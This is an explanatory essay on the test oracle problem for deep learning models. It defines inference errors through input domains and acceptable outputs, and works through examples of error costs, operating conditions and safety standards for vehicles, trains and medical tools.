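# The Test Oracle Problem in Deep Learning: Defining and Detecting Inference Errors

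## What is a test oracle, and why does a trained network lack one?

A test oracle is any source or procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Every test needs one, because running a program produces an output but doesn't show whether it is correct. An oracle is easy to find for much ordinary software, but deep learning models, the large networks of adjustable numbers used for image recognition, speech transcription and text generation, usually have no complete one. The difficulty of finding an oracle, or of testing without one, is called the oracle problem.

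A function that squares whole numbers is a simple example of software with a test oracle. Its specification, the statement of what the function must do, is to return i² for an input i. A test case is an input the tester chooses, such as 7. The tester works out the expected output, 49, from the specification, and the oracle is whatever supplies that 49 and compares the function's answer with it. If the function returns 48, it fails. Because the specification covers every whole number, the tester can also reach a verdict on an input nobody has considered before, such as 83,411.

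*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research from 1978 to 2012, defines an oracle more exactly. It is a partial function D that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and what the tester then observed, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that D may give a verdict on some inputs and none on others. The survey compares D with an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which covers every input and is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), so an unsound oracle lets errors through. D is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a), so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms, reporting failures where the program behaved correctly. Suppose a tester of the squaring function checks only that the output is not negative. That check is complete, since no square is negative, but badly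 unsound, since it accepts 48 as the square of 7.

### Where the idea comes from

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Four years later, Elaine Weyuker called programs without a practical oracle "non-testable". Her typical case was a program that people write to find an answer they don't already know. She and a colleague, Davis, had also proposed a partial remedy called the pseudo-oracle. This is a second program that another team writes independently, perhaps in another language, so that testers can compare the two outputs.

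Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics and sorted them by what determines whether a program's behaviour is correct. The largest group, 317, concerns specified oracles, which check a program against a formal statement of its behaviour, such as a mathematical model or an assertion (a condition in the code that must hold when the program reaches it). Another 245 concern derived oracles, which testers build from something other than a specification, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a pseudo-oracle, or a known relation between the outputs of several runs. A further 76 concern implicit oracles, which require no knowledge of the task because a crash or a memory leak is a fault in nearly any program. The remaining 56 deal with cases where none of these oracles is available and a person has to judge the output.

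All of these kinds of oracle have problems even in conventional software. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that real projects often lack the contracts, specifications and reference programs that would give precise verdicts. Tests that record a program's current behaviour and flag later changes are easier to get, but they cannot reveal faults that were already present when the behaviour was recorded.

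Implicit oracles are close to useless for a trained network. An image model that labels a photograph of a dog "cat" does not crash, finishes in the normal time, and returns a well-formed output. Somebody has to know what is in the photograph to tell that the label is wrong.

### Examples in place of a rule

In conventional programming, a person writes the rule. In machine learning, a developer chooses a general form of computation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights step by step until the outputs on a collection of examples come close to the labels, which are the answers people have recorded for those examples. The result is a trained model, and running it on an input is called inference. Developers use one part of the labelled examples, the training set, to adjust the weights, and hold back another part, the test set, to see how the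 model does on inputs not used in training. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes.

The organisers of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, supplied more than 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for checking progress during development and 100,000 for the final test (Liem and Panichella, 2020, *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*). Each image has a single label from a list of 1,000 categories. A typical network trained on these images returns a probability for each category, and the category with the highest probability counts as its answer.

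Developers use machine learning, Kästner (2025) writes in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, "precisely because we do not know how to specify and implement specific functions". Kästner compares two functions. One computes a tax deduction, and its documentation refers to the relevant part of the United States tax code. A programmer can implement the function from that description alone, and a tester can check it against the same description. The other function transcribes speech. Its documentation describes the output as the text spoken in an audio file, which defines the task clearly but gives no way to work out the right text for a particular recording.

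In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) expect conventional programming to remain cheaper for tasks that are easy to specify, such as fetching records from a database. Developers therefore tend not to use neural networks for such tasks, and the tasks they do use them for are disproportionately those for which nobody had an oracle to begin with.

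Kästner also cautions against overstating the contrast, since complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and engineers routinely work from vague or unfinished descriptions. But the vagueness differs in kind. People who disagree about a tax deduction can argue from the text of the tax code, whereas people who disagree about a mumbled word have no such text and can only replay the recording.

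Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, attribute the problem more to randomness. They argue that nobody can state the expected output in advance because learned systems use probabilistic reasoning and may give different outputs for the same input. Randomness does make outputs harder to compare with an expected output, but it doesn't seem to be the reason testers lack one. An image classifier with fixed weights will ordinarily return the same answer if it is run twice on one photograph, and the tester still has no rule for deriving the right answer.

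Whether a network has a test oracle depends more on its task than on the network itself. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes an unusual case in which an exact oracle exists. It tests a large language model that answers questions about a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a system that moves from state to state partly by choice and partly by chance. A model checker, a program that computes exact properties of such descriptions, correctly ranks the available actions in each state, and the test automatically compares the language model's answers with that ranking. The language model is no more transparent than other networks, but it has an exact oracle because its task was already defined mathematically.

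Where nobody has written a specification, the examples have to define the intended behavior, and they define it only in part. Suppose a developer has just three examples of the squaring function: 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, and 2 gives 4. The rule i² fits them, but so does i² + i(i−1)(i−2), which returns 15 for an input of 3 where squaring returns 9. Adding the example 3 gives 9 eliminates that formula, but multiplying its second term by (i−3) yields another that fits all four. However long the list, some other rule agrees with every example on it and differs from squaring at the next input. In practice, training methods tend to find rules that extend well beyond the examples, but that tendency comes from the method, since the examples alone do not single out the intended rule.

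Long before the rise of deep learning, Weyuker treated testing and learning from examples as inverse processes, according to Barr and colleagues. A tester starts with a program and looks for input–output pairs that capture everything it does and should do, while a learner starts with the pairs and derives a program. She counted a set of pairs as adequate only if the program derived from it is equivalent to both the program under test and the specification. This standard is out of reach for datasets because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and a trained network has no written specification to compare against.

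The labelled examples also cover very few of the possible inputs. The networks in Liem and Panichella's study take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value. That allows 256^150,528 possible inputs, a number with more than 360,000 digits, and the network returns a category for every one of them. The ImageNet challenge has about 1.4 million labels. The raw count exaggerates the gap, because nearly all the possible inputs are static that no one would ask about. Even so, the photographs that someone might sensibly ask about are far too many to label.

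### A problem that disappears and comes back

In conventional software, developers can decide on the expected outputs before or after they write the code, and someone who wasn't involved in the programming can supply them. Supervised learning can't start without expected outputs, because the model learns from labelled examples. Liem and Panichella therefore write that during training and evaluation, when every input already has a label, "one could argue there is no oracle problem".

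Once the model is in use, its inputs arrive without labels, and even powerful networks make mistakes that a human would not. Some of these mistakes occur on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The oracle problem then returns, and Liem and Panichella suspect that it may be harder than in classical software, since it now includes the question of what "correct" should mean.

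The argument seems right, but its first half concedes too much. Practitioners call their labels "ground truth", a term Barr and colleagues reserve for an imaginary oracle that is never wrong, but labels only record what some people answered. Training and test labels usually come from the same process, so they can share its mistakes. If the labellers consistently mistook one breed of dog for another, a model that reproduced the mistake would be scored as correct on the test set. An independent oracle might catch the error.

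Many teams now take a pre-trained language model and steer it with written instructions and a handful of examples, so it is less natural than it was in 2020 to assume that whoever builds a model has a labelled dataset. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a team that needed no labelled data for training usually has none for testing either. Such a team has an oracle problem from the first day. It may also find labels hard to produce, because a request for a summary, for example, has many acceptable answers, and the people writing the labels may disagree about what counts as correct.

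### Is a held-out test set oracle enough?

Common practice in machine learning in effect treats the test set as a sufficient oracle. Marijan and Gotlieb observe that software testers use "testing" to mean checking how a system behaves, including its correctness, robustness and reliability, among other properties, while machine learning researchers use it to mean estimating how accurate a model's predictions are. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks, which are shared datasets for comparing models' predictions, as the dominant way of evaluating models.

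There is a good case for measuring a model's error on held-out examples, which gives a precise figure without a written rule for recognising dogs. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that the model is fixed once training is over, so finding its error on these examples is just a matter of estimating a mean. (The error on the training set is a biased guide, because the model depends on those examples.) If a model is wrong on a share p of a population of inputs, and n test examples are drawn from it at random, the measured share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that is wrong 10% of the time and a test set of 50,000 images, that is about 0.13 percentage points.

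There is evidence that the method holds up under heavy use. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether years of tuning against the same ImageNet test set had produced models that were good at that test set and little else. They built a new test set following the original procedure and ran years' worth of published models on it. The models' accuracy fell, but their ranking held, according to *train test split* (2025), a blog post on this work.

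That result supports using the test set to choose between models, but it also shows that the accuracy figure may not hold on new data. The figure did not hold for the new images even though they were collected in an attempt to repeat the old procedure, and customers don't try to match the test data at all. Kästner describes a plausible hypothetical start-up whose transcription models beat the best competitors on academic test data. Its customers upload noisier recordings than those in the benchmark. Some find medical diagnoses wrongly transcribed with high confidence, and one reports that the transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible. Unless a customer complains, the team doesn't know how well the model is doing.

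Even a perfectly transferable accuracy figure would be an average. A hospital might learn from it that one transcript in ten is likely to contain a serious mistake, but not which ones. The figure also doesn't help a tester who wants to try a new input, such as a recording with a siren in the background or a photograph taken in fog, because that input has no label. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a test set of 50,000 images is a partial oracle, with verdicts only on those images. That is enough for some purposes, but a tester looking for individual inference errors, outputs that deviate from what the task requires, also needs verdicts on other inputs.

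### Asking a person

The remaining option is to have a person check each output. This works for many deep learning tasks, since people can recognise dogs and follow speech without being able to state the rules they use, but it is expensive. Kästner's example includes university researchers with about forty interviews to transcribe, each forty to ninety minutes long, at a time when human transcription took several days and cost about $1.50 a minute, or between $2,400 and $5,400 for the project. A tester who wants a reliable expected output for the same recordings has to buy the service that the software was supposed to replace. Terragni estimates that real confidence in a language model requires testing millions of inputs, because failures can be sparse and small changes of wording can trigger them, and concludes that hiring enough annotators is often not feasible.

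Barr and colleagues review ways to reduce the human's work. Testers can use fewer and shorter tests, or make the inputs easier to understand. In one set of case studies, people judged test strings faster and more accurately when a language model had made the strings readable. Researchers also found it feasible to have an online crowd judge outputs, but they had trouble explaining the task well enough for strangers to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Human judges also make mistakes. When they sorted rules that a tool called Daikon had inferred from runs of some Java programs, they misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

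Testers of neural networks can also label only the most suspicious cases. DeepGini, a method that Marijan and Gotlieb discuss, moves an input to the front of the labelling queue when the network gives similar probabilities to all the classes. This saves effort if similar probabilities are a good sign of error. But it puts high-confidence errors, like the wrongly transcribed diagnoses, at the back of the queue, where a tester with a limited budget may never reach them.

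Testers therefore use three substitutes for having a person judge every new output: labels people recorded earlier, relations that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, and the outputs of other models.

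## When does a wrong output count as an inference error?

An output is right or wrong only by reference to a task specification. In formal terms, a specification supplies a set D of inputs that the model must handle and, for each input x in D, a set A(x) of acceptable outputs. (This D is a set of inputs, unrelated to the oracle function D in Barr and colleagues' survey.) Write f(x) for the output that the trained model f returns for x. Then:

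f makes an inference error at x when x ∈ D and f(x) ∉ A(x).

For the squaring function, D is the set of whole numbers and A(7) contains only 49. For a model that names the animal in a photograph, D might be the set of daylight photographs that each show one pet, and if x shows a dog, A(x) might contain only "dog". If a model can return different outputs for the same input, each output gets its own verdict.

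A label is only evidence about A(x), not part of the definition, so an output can differ from the label without being an inference error. The label may be wrong, or it may be one of several acceptable outputs, as when a labeller wrote "sofa" and the model returned "couch".

### What a vague specification leaves undefined

Suppose the pet model labels a photograph of a fox "dog". This is an inference error if D covers all animals, but not if it covers only pets. If D is specified only as "photographs", it is unclear whether the output is an error, and a vendor can later excuse any embarrassing output by declaring the input out of scope. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) gives a more legitimate reason to exclude inputs. A search for failures might find that a car's object detector does equally badly in snow and in rain, but someone who knows that the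 car will run in a tropical city can disregard the snow. The failures in snow then no longer count as inference errors, even though the detector's outputs haven't changed.

Without a clear D, the error rate is also undefined. It is the probability that f(x) falls outside A(x) when x comes from the operating conditions, so defining it also requires stating how often each kind of input occurs. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from a European standards body, recommends weighting each test case by its probability of occurrence instead of dividing failed tests by all tests. Suppose a model gets all 100 foggy test images wrong and all 100 clear ones right. The simple ratio is 50%, but if fog makes up 2% of real operation and clear weather the rest, the weighted error rate is 2%.

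People use general-purpose models for almost anything, which makes D especially hard to state. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the lack of a defined operating envelope has made the risks of such models intractable to evaluate. The proposed remedy comes from automated driving, where an "operational design domain" describes the conditions in which developers intend a system to work properly. (Developers of road vehicles also have ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety, to guide them in drawing D.)

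A vague A(x) causes a different problem. If a speech model must "transcribe accurately", it is unclear whether an acceptable transcript has to include every "um". A transcript that omits them is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly an error, but one that changes "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty" is an error on any reading. A partial specification is therefore enough to judge many outputs. This is useful because ETSI considers it impossible to specify tasks such as detecting objects in road traffic correctly in every detail.

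A specification can also be precise and wrong. *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) adopts a distinction between a system's intended purpose, which someone has stated explicitly, and its aimed purpose, which people expect but haven't stated. Suppose a detector's specification lists only standing pedestrians, and the detector ignores a person lying in the road. The detector has met its intended purpose but not its aimed one. By the formal definition, it has made no inference error, and the specification needs correcting.

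### From a programmer's slip to a hazard

Inference errors go by many names. Machine learning researchers call them mispredictions or misclassifications, software testers often write "misbehaviour", and engineers working on automated driving may use "output insufficiency". *CAFD* (2026), a study of fault detection in neural networks, calls mispredictions "failures". *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses "failure" both for a service that users can't reach and for one that returns text with the wrong meaning.

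The word "error" is ambiguous. ETSI follows the glossary of the ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers. In that glossary, an error is a human action that leads to an incorrect result, a fault is a flaw in a component or system, and a failure is a deviation from the expected result. An inference error would then be a failure of one component, the model. Khlaaf follows another standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which "error" can also mean an incorrect state of the system.

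*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, mentions a train's obstacle detector that works well in almost all cases but has difficulty recognising wheelchair users. Suppose the difficulty arose because a programmer's script labelled people in wheelchairs as background in the training images. The flawed script and the wrong labels are faults. Later, a train's camera photographs a person in a wheelchair on a level crossing, an input well within D, and the detector reports an empty track. That output is an inference error. The train's control software has to brake for anyone on the track, but it receives no report of a person and doesn't brake, which is a system failure. The train travelling at full speed towards an occupied crossing is a hazard, which Khlaaf uses to mean a condition that can result in harm. The person may still avoid harm by getting clear in time.

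Faults and inference errors don't correspond one to one. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016), a developer's script labels all five cars in a small training set as animals, and the resulting model misclassifies another car. Correcting only one label makes no difference to the model, so the developer has to correct the whole group. One fault can also produce many errors, so *CAFD* warns that ranking test methods by the number of failures they find is misleading. It estimates the number of faults with a technique by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. An image network turns each misclassified image into a list of features, a second step compresses the lists, and a clustering algorithm groups images with similar features. Each cluster counts as one fault, so a hundred missed wheelchair users might count as one fault and ten unrelated errors as ten. The count is only an estimate, since images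 with similar features can still fail for different reasons.

An inference error can also occur without any fault. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, point out that a mismatch between expected and actual output indicates a fault in conventional software, but a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate one in a deep learning system. Whether it does depends largely on how "fault" is defined. According to *TopoMap* (2025), Humbatova and colleagues define a deep learning fault as a component's inadequacy for its task that results from a human mistake in development or training. If the railway's developers had collected wheelchair images carefully and the detector still missed one person at dusk, there would be an inadequacy but perhaps no mistake. Borg found "bug" too closely tied to source code and proposed "snag" for any gap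 between required and actual behaviour, and "dug" for a gap caused by inadequate training data.

The car industry has built this distinction into its standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers those caused by "functional insufficiencies". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that these insufficiencies are either gaps in the requirements or limits of the technology, and that a "triggering condition" is the circumstance in which one produces hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the sequence for an object detector whose detection rate is too low. Some combination of conditions in the scene triggers this insufficiency, the detector misses an object, and the miss contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

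According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 distinguishes functional insufficiencies from ISO 26262 faults because the two need different measures. That seems right for neural networks. An engineer can correct a faulty script, but when a detector misses a person at dusk, there may be no faulty line to correct. However, papers use the term "functional insufficiency" differently. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives misclassification itself as an example of a functional insufficiency, while *STEAM & MoSAFE* treats a missed object as the output error that an insufficiency causes. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that ISO 21448's definitions of hazard and functional insufficiency rest on "hazardous behaviour", a term the standard never defines.

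Some inference errors have no effect on the wider system. If the detector misses a person in one video frame but finds them in the next, a fraction of a second later, it has made an inference error, but the train still brakes. A system can also create a hazard while every component meets its specification, which is why Khlaaf objects to equating a system's safety with whether it does what was intended. For example, if a train is required to brake only for people on the track, it will run past someone leaning over the platform edge even though no component has failed.

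### Setting the acceptable outputs

A classifier's acceptable set A(x) depends on how finely the task divides its classes. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog. If a model returns "malamute" for a photograph of a Siberian husky, that is an inference error in an app for dog breeders but not in one that only has to tell dogs from cats. Merging classes can remove errors but never create them, since a model that gets the breed right also gets "dog" right. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list of classes. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, A(x) should contain the labels for both objects unless the specification defines which one to classify.

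When the output is a number, the acceptable set is usually an interval around the true value, and its width should depend on how the number is used. Suppose a model estimates the distance to an obstacle for a vehicle that travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If it starts braking when the estimate falls to 30 metres, an overestimate of 7 metres leaves 23 metres of real distance, which is just enough. An overestimate of 10 metres leaves only 20, so the vehicle hits the obstacle, whereas an underestimate of 10 metres makes it brake early. The interval can therefore be asymmetrical, and might run from 15 metres below the true distance to 7 metres above it.

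An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class. Testers usually compare a predicted box with the true one by their overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels sideways. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. The overlap is 3,000/5,000 = 0.6, so the prediction passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75, both of which are common in benchmarks. At 0.75 the tester would normally record two mistakes, a missed pedestrian and a box that matches nothing.

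Whether either threshold is suitable depends on how the software uses the box. Suppose another predicted box has the right width and top edge but stops 40 pixels short of the pedestrian's feet. It covers 40 × 60 = 2,400 of the true box's 4,000 pixels and nothing outside it, so its overlap is also 0.6. Both boxes may be good enough for software that only counts pedestrians. For software that estimates distance from the point where the feet meet the ground, the short box is much worse than the shifted one. No overlap threshold can distinguish them, so that software also needs a tolerance on the lower edge of the box.

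The specification must also define an output as either a single box or the whole list of boxes. If a detector finds nine of the ten pedestrians in an image, it is wrong on one output in ten when each pedestrian counts separately, but its only output is wrong when the image counts as a whole.

Free-text tasks have too many acceptable outputs to list, so a specification has to describe them by conditions. A hospital might accept any summary of a patient's record that mentions every allergy and adds nothing the record lacks. A(x) is then the set of all texts that meet those conditions, although competent readers may disagree about whether a particular text does. Similarity to a reference answer is a poor substitute for such conditions. If the reference summary is "The patient is allergic to penicillin", the output "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" shares six of its seven words with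 the reference but reverses its meaning. "Avoid penicillin because of a known allergy" shares only one word with the reference and is acceptable.

Sagar and colleagues offer a single formula for all these types of output. A scoring function m rates outputs, and Δ measures the discrepancy between the score of the output that people specify and the score of the model's output. The model fails under conditions C if

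Δ(m(y_human), m(y) | C) > ε

for a chosen ε of zero or more. A(x) is then the set of outputs whose discrepancy is at most ε. This is general enough to be useful, but it leaves the hard decisions to whoever chooses the score and the tolerance. For numerical predictions the paper suggests mean squared error. Squaring removes the sign, so a dangerous overestimate of distance counts the same as an equally large underestimate.

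For classification, Sagar and colleagues suggest cross-entropy, which for a single correct class equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that class. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. Its answer is wrong but passes if ε = 1, because −ln 0.4 is about 0.92. If ε = 0.5, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 fails even though its answer is right, because −ln 0.55 is about 0.60. Their image classification experiments avoid this problem by comparing the predicted class with the label. The penicillin problem remains in their experiments on summaries because they use BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference.

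### When some errors cost more than others

An output either belongs to A(x) or doesn't, but some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose two models each read 1,000 scans, of which 50 show cancer, and each makes 40 inference errors. The first misses 2 cancers and flags 38 healthy patients, while the second misses 20 cancers and flags 20 healthy patients. Both have an error rate of 4%. If a missed cancer does 50 times as much harm as a needless follow-up, the first model's errors do 2 × 50 + 38 = 138 units of harm and the second's do 20 × 50 + 20 = 1,020.

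Costs also give a reason to choose one decision threshold over another. Many classifiers return a probability p, and the threshold is how high p must be before the system acts. With the costs above, leaving a scan unflagged has an expected cost of 50p and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so flagging has the lower expected cost whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if the two mistakes had equal costs. This calculation relies on trustworthy probabilities, but ETSI warns that people often misread a network's output probabilities as its confidence.

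A hospital that chooses a 2% threshold knows it will flag many healthy patients. Those flags are inference errors if the task is to say whether cancer is present, but many of them are correct if the task is to pick out patients who need a second look.

### Is one wrong output a bug?

Researchers disagree over whether to call a single inference error a bug. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey by Zhang and colleagues, defines a bug as an imperfection in a component, such as the data or the learning program, that makes the system depart from what its developers require. The survey also uses "bug" for the departure itself, so the word covers both faults and inference errors. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues write in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) that this definition turns the testing of classifiers into a search for predictions that differ from the labels.

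Ghamizi and colleagues think this carries over too much from conventional software, where developers ideally fix every bug they find. They argue that a trained model doesn't have to be correct every time, so bugs are tolerable as long as their proportion stays within statistical limits. They also argue that an input a model gets wrong has many near-copies that it also gets wrong, so finding more of them adds little. They would rather judge testing by whether the bugs it finds help to improve the model. They examined 30 papers from leading software engineering venues and found that 21 did not improve correctness, generalisation or robustness.

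Grossmann and colleagues go further, holding that one counterexample, such as one wrong face recognition, cannot prove an error and that only a statistically significant number of false results amounts to "misbehavior". ETSI is more cautious. In its report, it accepts that a trained model will always have some "natural" error rate and that a single failed test doesn't directly indicate a fault, but it concedes that nobody has sufficiently defined which deviations count as individual failures.

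Under Sagar and colleagues' definition, which doesn't involve a rate, a single output can fail if it falls far enough short of what people specified. The formal definition with D and A(x) also applies to single outputs. This seems the better usage, because an error rate is the number of individual errors divided by the number of outputs. Grossmann and colleagues, for example, have to decide whether each result is false before they can count the false ones.

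Whether one inference error shows that a model violates a requirement depends on the form of the requirement. A single error violates the requirement "for every x in D, f(x) is in A(x)". One error is not enough to reject the requirement "the probability of an inference error is at most 2%", which takes a sample and a statistical test. Developers can impose both kinds of requirement on one model. For example, they might allow a medical assistant to misspell a drug's name in up to 2% of its answers but never to recommend a dose above the permitted maximum.

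The statistical view is easier to defend when the input doesn't determine the answer. A dry day doesn't make a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong. To check the forecast, someone has to collect many days with that same forecast and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. Recognition tasks are different, because there either is a person on the crossing or there isn't. ETSI describes object recognition as deterministic in principle, with chance entering because developers know too little about the inputs.

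There is also a practical reason to keep looking at single errors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning, and presenting such mistakes as unavoidable can make it harder to assign blame. *Planning for Mistakes* adds that a model's mistakes are not usually spread at random. Suppose wheelchair users make up one in 1,000 of the people on level crossings, and the train's detector misses all of them and nobody else. A railway that tolerates a 1% error rate would accept this detector's 0.1%, but anyone who looked through the missed images would see a wheelchair in every one.

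## Which inputs and conditions must the model handle?

The railway could have rejected the detector that misses wheelchair users before buying it by naming wheelchair users in the specification and setting a separate error limit for them. Such a specification has to state the operating conditions, which are the inputs, environment and circumstances of use in which the model must produce acceptable outputs. These conditions determine the set D in the definition of an inference error and how often each kind of input in D occurs.

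### Describing the conditions

Developers of automated vehicles usually write an operational design domain, or ODD. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) turn the ODD into a list of attributes for the images in a dataset, such as weather, type of road and the presence of pedestrians or animals. Engineers can then check whether the images cover the domain. Mattioli and colleagues concede that a real environment is often too complex to reduce to a clear input domain. If nobody thought to list an attribute, such as the presence of a wheelchair, the check won't reveal that it is missing from the images.

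*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the specification of a component that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. Hawkins describes the inputs in two ways. The semantic input space is the world in which the car drives, and the syntactic input space is the form of the data that reach the model, such as the size and resolution of the images. Both descriptions are necessary because the same foggy junction produces different inputs through different cameras. The training images therefore have to resemble those from the target vehicle's camera, including the position where it is mounted.

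The semantic description lists six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Even this simplified list allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, an average of less than one image per class for each combination. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers add synthetic rain, fog and glare where real images are scarce.

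Hawkins also requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 "over the features and ranges of variability" in the list. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The wording doesn't specify whether the component must reach 0.90 in every combination of conditions or only on average. If only the average counts, a component that fails in heavy rain at night could still pass.

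User conditions matter much more for a speech transcriber than for a stop-sign detector. A specification for the transcriber built by Kästner's hypothetical start-up might cover adult speakers of English, including speakers of African American vernacular, who record themselves on a phone while other people talk in the room. It might also state whether somebody reads each transcript before a doctor acts on it, since that affects which errors are tolerable.

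### How often each condition occurs

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes an inference error on 1% of inputs by day and 8% at night. If a tenth of its use is at night, its error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%.

If half of its use is at night, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%. With a limit of 2%, the same detector would be acceptable to a firm that delivers parcels mostly by day but not to a taxi company. The rate passes 2% once night use exceeds one seventh of the total, so the parcel firm might break the limit every winter, when days are shorter, without changing anything.

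Setting a separate limit for each condition avoids this. If the detector must stay below 2% by day and below 2% at night, it fails for both companies. That seems right, since accuracy by day doesn't protect a pedestrian crossing the road at night.

The frequencies also affect how good the model has to be. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and works out the permissible probability of missing any one sign. If the limit is one miss and the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the model may miss 0.5% of them. In a city where the car passes 2,000 over the same distance, the model may miss only 0.05%.

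Developers can estimate how often each condition occurs from weather records or logs of earlier use. *VisMoDAl* (2025), which presents a tool for examining models that describe images in words, defines robustness as a model's average performance when each kind of image damage occurs about as often as it does in the real world. Researchers without such estimates often treat all levels of damage as equally likely, which is convenient but doesn't reflect the conditions in any particular place.

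Training data can deliberately differ from the inputs the model receives in operation. Hawkins recommends training on equal numbers of each type of road sign, so that the model learns the rare ones, but warns against balancing the verification data in the same way. Balanced verification data would give deer warnings as much weight in the error rate as speed limit signs, which are more common on real roads.

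### Which inputs are valid?

Conventional programs often check their own inputs. A square-root function for positive numbers should raise an exception if it receives a negative one. A neural network accepts any input of the right size and format, so a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore uses human judgement to define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The picture of the car is invalid for the animal classifier because none of the labels fits it.

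Valid inputs need not be realistic. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered image of a dog that looks nothing like a real photograph but is still recognisable as an animal. Validity matters for testing because many methods create new inputs by altering old ones, and an error on a meaningless picture is not evidence of a fault in the model.

Validity also differs from being within the operating conditions. If a pet classifier's specification covers only daylight photographs, a flash photograph of a cat at night is valid but outside D. Conversely, mud will sometimes cover a car's camera during operation, making its images invalid for the task of naming objects because nobody can label what lies behind the mud. Testers may reasonably leave such images out when they measure recognition, but the specification still has to cover them.

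The definition works poorly where people can't do the task. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) concerns a model that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. Hardly anyone could confidently state the charge from the battery's electrical readings, so taken literally, the definition makes every input invalid. For that task it makes more sense to count an input as valid if the readings are physically possible, and to get the expected output from a laboratory measurement.

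### What should happen outside the domain?

If the specification stops at the edge of D, the animal classifier may call a car a dog without breaking any requirement.

Developers can instead require the model to abstain on unwanted inputs. This brings those inputs into D and makes "no answer" their only acceptable output, so calling the car a dog becomes an inference error. It also makes testing easier, because a tester only needs to know that a picture shows no animal to judge the output, and can use any large collection of car pictures.

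A system can reject inputs before they reach the model. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing stage may reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged sensor, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. This catches poor-quality images but not clear images of things the model was not built to handle, such as a sign from another country. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks the model's outputs during operation and keeps them within a predefined safe range, however unfamiliar the input. Such a monitor could flag an output in which a pedestrian moves at 200 kilometres an hour. It would be less likely to detect that the model had missed a pedestrian, because an empty road is a plausible output.

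A weaker measure is for the system to give its answer with a warning that it is doubtful. The warning helps a radiologist, who can look at the scan again, but not a sleeping passenger in a driverless car.

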